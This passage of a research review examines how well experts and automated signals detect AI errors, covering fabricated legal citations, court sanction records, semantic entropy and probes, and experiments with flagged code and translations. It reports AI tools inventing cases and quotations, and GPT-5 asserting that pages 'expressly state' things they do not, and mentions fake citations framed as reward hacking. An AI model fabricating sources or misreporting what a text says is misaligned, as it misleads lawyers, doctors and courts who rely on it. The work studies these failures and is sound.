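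Other answers misdescribe a real case. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) shows a court filing that cites Zubulake v. UBS Warburg correctly but quotes a sentence about lawyers' duties that the opinion does not contain. A search finds the case, which may falsely reassure the reader. To notice the error, a lawyer has to open the opinion and check the quotation. If a filing paraphrases instead, the lawyer has to read enough to decide whether the opinion supports the point. The model has probably seen the name and number of a well-known case many times and writes them with high probability, so any uncertainty would have to show in the words that describe the ruling.

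An answer can cite the right law and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) describes a buyer who, after the seller breaks their contract, hires someone else to complete the transaction without telling the seller in writing, then sues for the cost. The buyer cannot recover the money, because India's amended Specific Relief Act requires at least 30 days' written notice. Looking up the Act confirms only that it exists. To catch the error, a lawyer has to know the current rule or work through the problem again. Repeated sampling would reveal uncertainty if only some of the model's answers said the buyer could recover the cost, but not if every answer applied the old rule.

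### Court records of missed errors

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists court decisions about material that a party's AI tool made up. One early entry is Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 New York decision about a lawyer's filing that contained ten fabrications from ChatGPT. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

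Some lawyers, including very senior ones, clearly miss invented cases. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes a King's Counsel (a leading barrister) who apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria for citing nonexistent judgments in a murder case. But the database also includes people who represent themselves, whose share of the cases has risen every year, according to Liu and colleagues.

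The database can't show what share of invented cases lawyers catch, because a case that a lawyer deletes from a draft leaves no public record. A thousand faulty filings could mean that lawyers missed half of 2,000 faulty drafts or 1% of 100,000. Charlotin says in a description reprinted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations.

Many people who filed hallucinated citations probably never checked them. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. Looking up a handful of those citations would probably have made anyone suspicious. In a Delaware case covered by Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. These cases are evidence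 about whether people check, while sensitivity depends on how many errors they miss when they do.

Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look for false citations, and they sometimes find them. A New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In Noland v. Land of the Free, a 2025 California appeal that Verma discusses, the opposing lawyers seem to have learned of the fabrications only after the court raised the issue. The court refused to award those lawyers sanctions, partly for that reason.

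John and colleagues asked 380 Indian law students to rate, out of 5, how often they checked citations. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. The researchers suggest that bad experiences make students more careful, but it is just as plausible that students who check more find more fabrications. In that case, some of those who reported none had missed them.

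### Looking citations up

Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT, released from late 2023 to late 2025, and looked up more than 8,000 case citations in the results. They counted a citation as bad if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reference number. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were bad. The share fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations would contain about two bad ones. The later models also cited more cases per document, including less famous ones that a lawyer is less likely to know.

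Asking a model for sources can increase fabrication. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked open models questions about case law, science and medicine, with and without a request for citations. The request sharply raised the fabrication rate of chat-trained models in all three fields, while three of the four models without chat training fabricated less. Lawyers can hardly avoid asking for citations, since they need authorities to cite.

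Looking up a citation detects invented cases much better than a lawyer's intuition or a model's uncertainty, but it can raise false alarms. CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, is incomplete, and it returned nothing for 132 correct citations in Liu and colleagues' test set. They set up Gemini 2.5 Flash as an automated checker with search tools, and it wrongly flagged 65.9% of these citations. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often tried other sources before deciding. Paid databases such as Westlaw have better coverage, but people without a lawyer often have no access to them. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one tribunal there said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

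Naboulsi had a similar problem with a language model that searched the web to check whether citations were real. When its searches got worse, the model failed to confirm genuine works and so overstated the rate of fabrication. A failed search is therefore a reason to check other sources, especially for an obscure case.

### Opening the cited case

Legal research tools that search a database before answering should invent fewer cases, but their answers are still often wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders said that misleading summaries were harder to notice than obvious citation errors. One had asked about temporary insanity in Missouri and received a plausible answer citing a case that did not say what the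 tool claimed.

Verma tested whether language models could catch such errors when given the cited text. He took real citations from US court opinions and briefs and either substituted another case or changed only the page number. The fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the substitutions when the new case was unrelated. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in the opinions and 52% to 83% in the briefs. The models were checking citations against a source, so their verdicts are not confidence signals.

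For roughly two-thirds of the wrong pages GPT-5 accepted, its explanation used the words "expressly states" or "explicitly says" about something that wasn't on the page. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have little reason to doubt it. Among the wrong pages it accepted for passages with a quotation, 92% were missing the quoted words. An ordinary text search would have caught most of these errors, though it would also flag valid quotations that a lawyer had shortened or altered.

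Some of the differences between models come from strictness. Verma remarks that Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on wrong pages than Anthropic's smaller, less capable models. In court opinions it caught 36.5% of them, but it also rejected just 4.1% of valid citations. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 59.8% and rejected 13.1%. Under the normal-curve formulas, both have a d′ of about 1.4, so they were about equally good at telling right pages from wrong ones. Verma also tried telling the models to check the page itself, and concluded that this made them more sceptical but not more selective. But Claude Opus 4.6 did become more selective, with d′ rising to about 1.7. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, d′ fell from 1.4 to 1.1.

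Three legal analysts with litigation experience labelled 23 citations from opinions and 23 from briefs. They matched the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, with individual scores ranging from 70% to 96%. On an even mix of valid citations and citations to the wrong page, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would have matched about 73% of the labels for opinions. The analysts look better, but their sample was small and had a different mix of errors. They could also read the whole opinion, while the models saw only the cited page.

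Two problems weaken the result for briefs. All three analysts labelled a shared set of ten citations, and the published agreement statistics imply that 28 of their 30 verdicts were the same. Giving that verdict every time would have matched theirs almost perfectly, so these ten citations are little evidence of whether analysts can tell good citations from bad. Verma was also using the analysts to validate the labels, so some apparent mistakes may be correct verdicts on altered pages that still supported the point.

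Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a harder task, in which it had to find the sources itself. They planted errors in excerpts from briefs and allowed the model up to 30 steps to search databases and read opinions. It found 84.4% of the errors, including 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. (Free databases often lack the official page numbers.) About six in ten of its flags were false. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its flags were false. The GPT-5 agent also found more than ten genuine citation mistakes in the original briefs, which lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts before 2022. Lawyers evidently miss small citation errors in their own work too.

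A lawyer may not fix an error properly even when it is pointed out. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases.

### Signals on legal text

A model's wording gives little warning that a citation is wrong. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models to supply case citations from memory, and the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. On the tasks that relied most on recall, 20 of the models named a specific but wrong or poorly matching authority more than 94% of the time.

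The model's internal activity is more informative, at least about invented details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to score each name, date and citation as a model writes it (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025). One of their test sets has 1,000 prompts, divided evenly among medicine, law, biographies and requests for references. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B on the whole set.

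| Signal | AUROC | Invented details caught at 10% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 29% |
| Perplexity | 0.73 | 34% |
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 37% |
| Linear probe | 0.89 | 70% |
| Probe with small changes to the model | 0.93 | 78% |

If a memo contained 100 such details and five were invented, the linear probe would flag three or four of the invented ones and nine or ten of the real ones. A lawyer would then have about 13 details to look up instead of 100.

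Those rates may not hold for legal research. Obeso and colleagues give no separate score for law, and their legal prompts ask for the factual background of landmark US cases, because the models often refused to discuss less famous ones. Lawyers more often need a point of law from a case they don't already know. The labels also came from another model with web search, which missed about a fifth of the planted errors in a check and rejected 16% of the sound details. The researchers consider false relations between real things a core limitation of their method, and citing a famous case for something it did not decide is an error of that kind.

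Stated confidence performed badly on wrong conclusions. John and colleagues put 60 scenarios in Indian contract law to three chat services and asked for a verdict, the supporting law and a confidence from 1 to 10. If a lawyer had treated any score below 9 as a warning, the results would have been:

| Service | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 of 60 | 3 of 7 |
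| Perplexity | 14 of 60 | 5 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 19 of 60 | 0 of 19 |

John and colleagues do not report how many correct answers scored below 9, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They acknowledge that they probably raised the scores by prompting each service to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. In one scenario the law was unsettled because India's Supreme Court had withdrawn an earlier ruling on the question. The researchers wanted the services to point out that uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with an instruction to be definitive.

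They suspect that the services repeat old rules because judgments from before a 2018 change in the law greatly outnumber later ones in the training text. All three services did worst on the ten scenarios about that change, but the evidence is thin because each got only one more wrong there than on the ten about damages and contract terms. If they are right, the services would give the same wrong answer each time they were asked, and semantic entropy would miss these errors too.

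Some legal test data also has labels based on agreement between answers. Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked models to state the main ruling of a case and judged which statements were hallucinated by whether two model answers were consistent. Testing semantic entropy against such labels would be partly circular, because semantic entropy also measures agreement between answers. When Liu and colleagues checked 300 of these statements against legal databases, they confirmed only 42 as correct.

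### What a direct test would need

A fair test would use an open model's own mistakes on questions from legal practice. Specialists with full database access would decide which answers were wrong and whether the error was an invented case, a misdescribed case or a wrong conclusion. Practising lawyers in the same field would then rate how suspicious they found each answer, first from the text alone and then with a database. The researchers would compare the share of wrong answers the lawyers caught with the share the automated signal caught at the same false-alarm rate.

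An automated citation lookup should run first. Otherwise, a signal could get most of its score from flagging invented cases, which the lookup would catch anyway, and seem useful while missing the misdescribed cases and wrong conclusions that take up lawyers' time.

The time required may explain why nobody seems to have done this. Reliably telling a sensitivity of 50% from one of 65% takes roughly 170 wrong answers. At the error rates of 17% to 33% from the test of legal research tools, researchers would need 500 to 1,000 answers to get that many wrong ones, and more if they want a separate result for each kind of error. At ten minutes per answer, a lawyer would need 85 to 170 hours to read them all once.

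## Which errors do experts see that signals miss, and the reverse?

Most automated signals measure a model's uncertainty, so they work best on wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next. An expert compares an answer with what they know about the subject and the case, and can catch a mistake that the model makes every time. But experts also accept fluent errors that fit their expectations, and neither experts nor signals are good at detecting what an answer leaves out. The evidence is fairly strong for signals but thinner for experts.

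### Varying and steady errors

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked which sport Masahito Noto plays. It answered "baseball" all three times, but Noto plays football. When the question was who composed "The Mission", the wrong answers differed between attempts. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect varying errors like these, which they call confabulations, and not steady errors like "baseball". They say it does not help with mistakes that a model has learned from its training text or makes through faulty reasoning.

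Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder steady errors are to detect. They gave science and trivia questions to four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples and called the error steady only if all 15 meant the same as the original. They tested how well each signal separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and question sets.

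| Signal | Varying errors | Steady errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe that also uses a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy is partly true by definition. An error counts as steady because new samples agree with it, and that agreement also makes semantic entropy low. The measure can even do worse than chance at telling steady errors from correct answers, because some correct answers vary a little across samples and so have higher entropy than the errors.

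Darshan and colleagues faced the same circularity. They kept their grouping of errors but switched to measures they hadn't used to create it, such as how much the wording of the full responses differed. Steady errors were still harder to detect for every model and question set, but the gap in AUROC shrank from about 0.4 to between 0.08 and 0.29.

Tan and colleagues' probe does not compare samples, so its lower scores on steady errors do not follow by definition. It still caught many of these errors, which suggests that a model's activations can carry some trace of an error even when its answers never change. When the probe was trained on one question set and tested on the other, its scores on steady errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

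How much this matters depends on how many errors are steady. Farquhar and colleagues argue that varying errors were a principal category in the models they tested, because semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could also detect other kinds. A rough calculation supports this. With two kinds of error, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by their shares of the errors. In Tan and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on steady ones. If those averages also held for Farquhar and colleagues' models and questions, their overall figure of 0.79 would imply that a little over three-quarters of the errors were varying.

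The share of errors that vary across repeated answers is probably falling. Tan and colleagues compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models and found that larger models made far fewer of these errors, but about as many or slightly more steady errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) adds that models increasingly express uncertainty, so the remaining errors are mostly confident. If half of all errors were steady, the AUROC of semantic entropy would drop to 0.67 even if the method stayed the same.

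The share of errors that are steady also depends on the model. Darshan and colleagues used a looser definition, counting an error as steady if at least two of three answers matched. Steady errors made up 59% to 77% of all errors for three of their models but only 16% to 30% for the fourth, Dream. Of 347 questions that both Dream and another model, LLaDA, got wrong, 181 produced steady errors in LLaDA and varying ones in Dream. Switching models could therefore make a hospital's signal much better or worse, even if the overall error rate stayed the same.

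A model can have the right information and still repeat an error. *HACK* (2025) describes errors that models make with high certainty despite having the correct knowledge. Changing the prompt may expose some of these errors. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) found more than 50% inconsistency across prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, and concludes that detection methods "detect consistency, not correctness".

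Another option is to consult a second model. When Qwen2.5-14B made a steady error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer to a second model and trained a probe on that model's activations as well. In one test on steady errors, the AUROC was 0.83 with the answering model's activations, 0.87 with the second model's, and 0.88 with both. Nearly all the useful information was in the second model's activations, so this signal is closer to a second opinion than to a measure of the answering model's doubt.

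### Four wrong answers

Some hypothetical medical answers show how these differences play out.

A doctor asks a model for the dose of apixaban, an anticoagulant, for a patient with atrial fibrillation who has no reason to take a reduced dose. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day, but the model answers 10 mg. Ten further samples give 5 mg five times, 2.5 mg three times and 10 mg twice. Their semantic entropy is 1.03, compared with 0.67 in the sotorasib example. A cardiologist would reject 10 mg immediately, but a doctor who rarely prescribes the drug might accept it, because patients with a blood clot do take 10 mg for the first week. The high entropy suggests an error that this second doctor might miss, but it does not show which dose is right.

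Signals have a harder time detecting an outdated guideline that is widely repeated. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of high-risk infants to withhold peanuts until the age of three. Later research showed that eating peanut early helps prevent peanut allergy, and since 2017 US guidelines have recommended introducing it in the first year. If a model has learned the old rule and repeats it in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0 and the token probabilities are likely to be high. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes comparison with external evidence as the most direct way to detect this kind of error.

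A paediatrician who keeps up with the guidelines would notice the mistake, but one who trained in 2003 and has not kept up might agree with the model, because both learned the rule from the same literature. Checking the answer with a second model might not help much either. The 9.6% overlap comes from a single pair of models, and models probably share more errors when the wrong answer was once standard advice.

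In the third case, the model correctly gives the dose and common side effects of sildenafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, but does not mention that patients who take nitrates for angina must not use it. Every statement in the answer is true, so a token-level signal has no false word to mark. For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into factual claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measure the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. The missing warning is not among the claims, so the model writes no question about it.

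Comparing whole sampled answers could reveal a missing warning about taking nitrates with sildenafil if some samples included it and others did not. But it would also flag every harmless difference in what the answers cover. Most doctors know about this interaction, but they may miss the omission because nothing in the answer reminds them of it. A checklist of contraindications would probably work better than either the doctor's reading or the confidence signal.

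In the last case, a patient mentions during a visit that penicillin once made her throat swell. The doctor has not recorded this yet, and the model, working from her chart, recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. All ten samples agree, and they may be right for the patient described in the chart. The allergy is neither in the prompt nor in anything the model has learned, so no signal computed from the model could detect the error, and only the doctor can catch it.

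With the allergy in the prompt, the model could get the answer right, but if it still recommended amoxicillin, a signal might not reveal the mistake. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 signals on three small, older open models. Most families of signals averaged close to chance at detecting statements that contradicted a supplied document or had no support in it. For Llama-2-13B, response length predicted these errors better than any of the 46 signals, with an AUROC of 0.75. A signal that explicitly compares the text with the document, like the discharge-summary classifier described earlier, is a better choice for this kind of error.

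### Scientists and models on the same items

Wen and colleagues' students and probe both did badly on programs from the same model. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison in neuroscience. Their paper, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, introduced a test called BrainBench, based on 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each abstract, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". People and models then had to pick the genuine version. Because the items were altered abstracts rather than model answers, the test measures how well people and models recognise a false result, not how well they catch a model's mistakes.

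The 171 participants were mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, with an average of ten years' experience in neuroscience. Each judged nine pairs, six from the main set and three from another 100 that GPT-4 had written, and rated their confidence and expertise on every pair. Fifteen language models, all from 2023 or earlier, processed the two versions in each pair separately. The researchers took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice and the difference in perplexity as its confidence.

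On average, the models chose correctly 81.4% of the time and the neuroscientists 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Every model beat the human average, including those with only 7 billion parameters. Human accuracy rose only to 66.2% among the fifth of responses with the highest self-rated expertise.

Confidence was more informative, as both people and models were right more often when they were more confident. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on the GPT-4 pairs, neuroscientists were right 63.2% of the time at low confidence, 66.5% at moderate confidence and 81.9% at high confidence. At high confidence they were about as accurate as the models' overall average, but only 144 of their 503 responses were in that group.

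The pairs that were difficult for people also differed from those that were difficult for models. The average correlation in difficulty was 0.75 between two models but 0.15 between a model and the neuroscientists. Some of that gap is probably noise, because each pair's human score averages only about five judgments.

The models' lead would probably be smaller in ordinary fact-checking. BrainBench compares two versions of the same abstract, so an unusual topic affects both perplexities about equally and its effect largely cancels out. A doctor checking a chatbot has only one answer and no genuine version to compare it with. Perplexity then also depends on how common the subject and its vocabulary are, as it did for the lists of diagnoses discussed earlier.

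The other reason is that perplexity was used to measure how well a result fitted the patterns in the scientific literature, not to check the models' own answers. That fit is closer to what an expert judges. The models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the result, so they were evidently using the background and methods too. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models' measure of fit may still differ from a scientist's judgement. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that language models perform equally well on scientific text that runs forward and backward.

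A newer test is more favourable to experts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Scientists working in the relevant subfield, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, got about 20% right. The 15 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got 14% to 26%.

The scientists and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The scientists' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Since the scientists were right only 20% of the time overall, at most about a fifth of their answers can have been to questions they rated most feasible.

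The scientists' ratings also predicted which questions the models would get right, and more accurately than the models' own ratings. An expert can therefore sometimes tell that a model is likely to fail without seeing its answer. Question format may explain part of this result. Models generally did best on multiple choice and worst on numerical answers, and scientists may have rated multiple-choice questions as more feasible. Sehwag and colleagues also tested only ratings that the models wrote down, not token probabilities or probes. On the specialist medical questions discussed earlier, however, token probabilities did no better than chance either.

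Physicians sometimes find the correct diagnosis when a model misses it. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, individual models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in about a third of those cases. A physician who reaches the right diagnosis independently has a reason to object to a wrong one on the screen, but may not reject it.

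That advantage may disappear when the model is much stronger than the physicians. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with intermediate and senior physicians on 40 cases. The model diagnosed 36 correctly, including 13 that most physicians in both groups got wrong before they had any help. Most physicians in both groups were also wrong on each of the four cases that the model missed. Four errors are too few for a firm conclusion, and a minority of physicians may have diagnosed some of those cases correctly.

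*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) compared a monitor that translates a model's internal state into plain language with two physicians who read medical answers. Overall, the monitor detected more of the manipulated answers than the physicians did.

### Adding the two judgments together

If experts and models make different mistakes, combining their judgments should beat either alone. In the journal version of their paper, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 100 BrainBench pairs that GPT-4 had written. They used three Llama 2 chat models, chosen because they were only slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists. The method is a logistic regression:

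p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M)))

Here p is the probability that the first version is genuine. The human term x_H is the person's confidence, positive if they chose the first version and negative if they chose the second. The model term x_M is the difference in perplexity, signed the same way. The weights β come from pairs with known answers, and a larger weight means that a person's or model's confidence is a better guide to the truth. Each additional person or model adds a term.

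For example, suppose that β₀ is 0, β_H is 0.015 and β_M is 4. A neuroscientist chooses the first version with a confidence of 80 out of 100, and the model chooses the second because its perplexity is 0.1 lower. The sum is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so p is 0.69 and the team follows the neuroscientist. If the perplexity difference were 0.5, the sum would be −0.8, p would be 0.31, and the team would follow the model.

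Adding a neuroscientist improved the accuracy of all seven possible teams of the three models, counting each model alone as a team. A single model also gained more from a neuroscientist than from a second model, even though the second model was more accurate than the neuroscientist. This makes sense if models tend to fail on the same pairs. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers et al., 2022) reports a similar finding for image recognition, where a person could improve the result even when working with a more accurate machine.

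When Yáñez and colleagues gave every judgment on BrainBench the same confidence, adding a neuroscientist no longer reliably improved the teams. If confidence doesn't vary in a team of one person and one model, then under the formula the member with the larger weight wins every disagreement, so a less accurate neuroscientist can almost never change the outcome.

The neuroscientists made their choices without seeing the model's, and a formula combined the two afterwards. A professional who uses a chatbot usually reads its answer first, which could make their errors more like the model's and reduce the benefit of combining their judgments.

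### Which detector suits which error

The table combines these results with those from medicine, programming and law. Evidence is direct if experts and models, or signals computed from the models, were tested on the same items.

| Type of error | Better detector | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A detail that changes between attempts, such as an arbitrary dose | Signal, unless the reader knows the fact well | Strong for signals on short questions, but no direct comparison |
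| An outdated rule that the model repeats every time | Expert with current knowledge, or a check against the source | Strong that repeated sampling fails, weak that experts succeed |
| An omission | Neither | Weak, and mostly based on how each method works |
| Conflict with a fact that only the expert knows | Expert | Certain that signals fail, but only one small trial of clinicians |
| Conflict with a supplied document | Expert with the document, or a signal that compares the answer with it | Moderate, from separate studies |
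| A false research result shown beside the true one | Model's perplexity | Strong and direct, but for altered abstracts |
| A prediction that the available facts cannot support | Expert | Direct, but only against the models' own written ratings |
| A wrong answer to a specialist-level medical question | Unknown | Signals are near chance, and nobody has tested specialists on the same answers |
| A faulty program | Signal for Python, neither for Java | Moderate, mostly from separate studies |
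| An invented legal citation | Neither, since a database search is better | Strong for the search, but no comparison of lawyers with signals |

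## Do experts catch more errors when flags are shown?

Experts sometimes catch more errors when software flags the doubtful parts of an answer, but they leave many flagged errors uncorrected. In an experiment with professional translators, highlights based on the model's uncertainty marked all 13 planted errors, yet translators who saw the highlights made only 60% of the possible corrections, compared with 44% for those who didn't. Programmers did not measurably benefit from highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability.

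The researchers gave people the same material with and without flags, so these comparisons are direct, but few involve doctors and none involve lawyers. No published trial seems to have shown clinicians a language model's token probabilities or semantic entropy beside its answer. The closest evidence is a small pilot of flags on medical summaries and a trial in which pharmacists worked with an image-recognition model.

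### Unlikely code and faulty code

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested highlights on 30 employees of a large technology company, half of whom had written Python for more than five years. Each programmer was given three short tasks with flawed solutions written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and had ten minutes to repair each solution. One solution had no highlights, another had highlights on every token to which Codex had given a probability below 0.694, and the third had them on tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

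The researchers identified those likely edits by asking nine other programmers to repair the same solutions. Six worked on each task, and the researchers highlighted any token that at least four of them had changed. Their "edit model" is a record of earlier programmers' changes to the same code. It shows what a very good highlight could achieve, but a company that wanted an edit model for new code would have to train it on logs of its programmers' edits. The two kinds of highlight covered almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters.

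| | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Likely edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time, in minutes (limit 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Programmers' rating of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers worked faster with highlights on likely edits than with highlights on unlikely tokens (p = 0.003). They were also faster than programmers without highlights, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). The time limit probably hid part of it, since 44% of programmers ran out of time with likely edits highlighted, compared with 70% in each of the other conditions. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The experiment is fair evidence that highlighting likely edits saves time, but not that either kind of highlight helps programmers fix more code.

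A token can have a low probability because there were several good options. For example, when naming a running sum, a model might give "total" a probability of 0.4, "result" 0.3 and "s" 0.2. All three would work, but each falls below 0.694 and would be highlighted. The same happens when there are several reasonable ways to begin a loop or write a comparison. Conversely, if the model has already taken a wrong approach, it may give the faulty token a probability near 1.

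One of the three tasks was to convert a number to base 7, and Codex's solution added an extra "0" to every result. Highlighting unlikely tokens marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", while highlighting tokens likely to be edited marked only the "0". Codex is long out of date, but newer models can also choose from many acceptable variable names.

The entropy of a program's most uncertain token predicts fairly well whether the program will fail its tests, as an earlier section explained. That result is compatible with this one, because a signal can correctly identify a faulty program and still mark the wrong place in it.

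The programmers didn't edit everything the software marked. They left 74% of the unlikely tokens unchanged with highlights and 77% without. One participant said of these highlights that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Of the tokens they were likely to edit, the programmers left 35% unchanged with highlights and 54% without.

Accurate highlights may lead programmers to overlook other errors. In the base-7 task, deleting the highlighted "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in one case that the tests didn't cover. About the same share of programmers stopped there in every condition (three of nine with the likely edits highlighted, three of ten with unlikely tokens highlighted and two of eleven with no highlights). Those who saw the likely edits submitted the incomplete repair sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes with unlikely tokens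 highlighted and 7.5 with no highlights. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that flagging one fault can make the rest of the code look finished.

### Thirteen planted errors

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. The task resembles that of the physicians who edited AI-written replies to patients. NLLB, an open translation model, produced the drafts from biomedical abstracts and social media posts. The 42 participants were professional translators from English into Italian or Dutch. Six corrected the drafts in advance, 24 did the main task, and 12 judged the results.

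The researchers divided the 24 translators into four groups of six, three for each language, with a mix of fast and slow workers in each group:

- One group saw no highlights.
- One saw highlights based on the model's uncertainty. The researchers ran the model ten times with random parts of its network switched off, and marked the words whose probabilities varied most.
- One saw highlights from XCOMET, a detector trained on translation errors that people had marked.
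- One saw highlights on words that at least two of the three advance translators for that language had changed.

Before computing the highlights, the researchers planted 13 critical errors in the drafts for each language. They swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms and, in an Italian abstract, replaced the enzyme alkaline phosphatase with protein kinase. Each group of six translators therefore had 78 chances to correct a planted error.

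| Highlights | Planted errors marked | Corrections made (of 78) | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 34 | 19 | 24 |
| Model's uncertainty | 100% | 47 | 42 | 18 |
| Trained detector | 62% | 47 | 28 | 30 |
| Other translators' consensus | 65% | 49 | 6 | 32 |

Sarti and colleagues report a gain of 16 to 20%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, translators with highlights corrected about 40% more of the planted errors than translators without them.

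Much of that gain comes from a single document with three corrupted acronyms. The translators without highlights corrected none of these in 18 chances, while those who saw the model's uncertainty corrected eight. On the other ten errors, the translators without highlights made 57% of the possible corrections and the three groups with highlights made 65% to 70%. Highlights may be especially useful for acronyms, which are easy to skim past, but one document is weak evidence for that.

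Another planted error removed the word "no" from the statement that a study had found no significant differences. The uncertainty highlights marked this error in both languages, but only two of the six translators who saw them corrected it, compared with three of the six who saw no highlights. When a word is missing, highlights can only mark the words around it, which look correct.

The perfect marking of planted errors also probably makes the uncertainty signal look better than it is, since the translation model had not written those errors. The last two columns of the table show how many major errors of any kind the judges found in a sample of 148 passages after editing, averaged over the three translators in each group. (The unedited drafts had 55 in Italian and 39 in Dutch.) Italian translators who saw the model's uncertainty left more than twice as many major errors as those without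 highlights, while Dutch translators who saw it left fewer. The consensus highlights had the opposite pattern. With three people in each group, one careless or careful translator can outweigh any effect of the highlights, so these counts don't show that highlights did harm. But the gain on planted errors did not clearly extend to errors in general. The judges' overall quality scores differed little between the groups.

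Highlights had no consistent effect on speed. Compared with a later task without highlights, two-thirds of the translators were slower on the biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, and two-thirds were faster on the social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but quickly fix a highlighted phrase that is just awkward.

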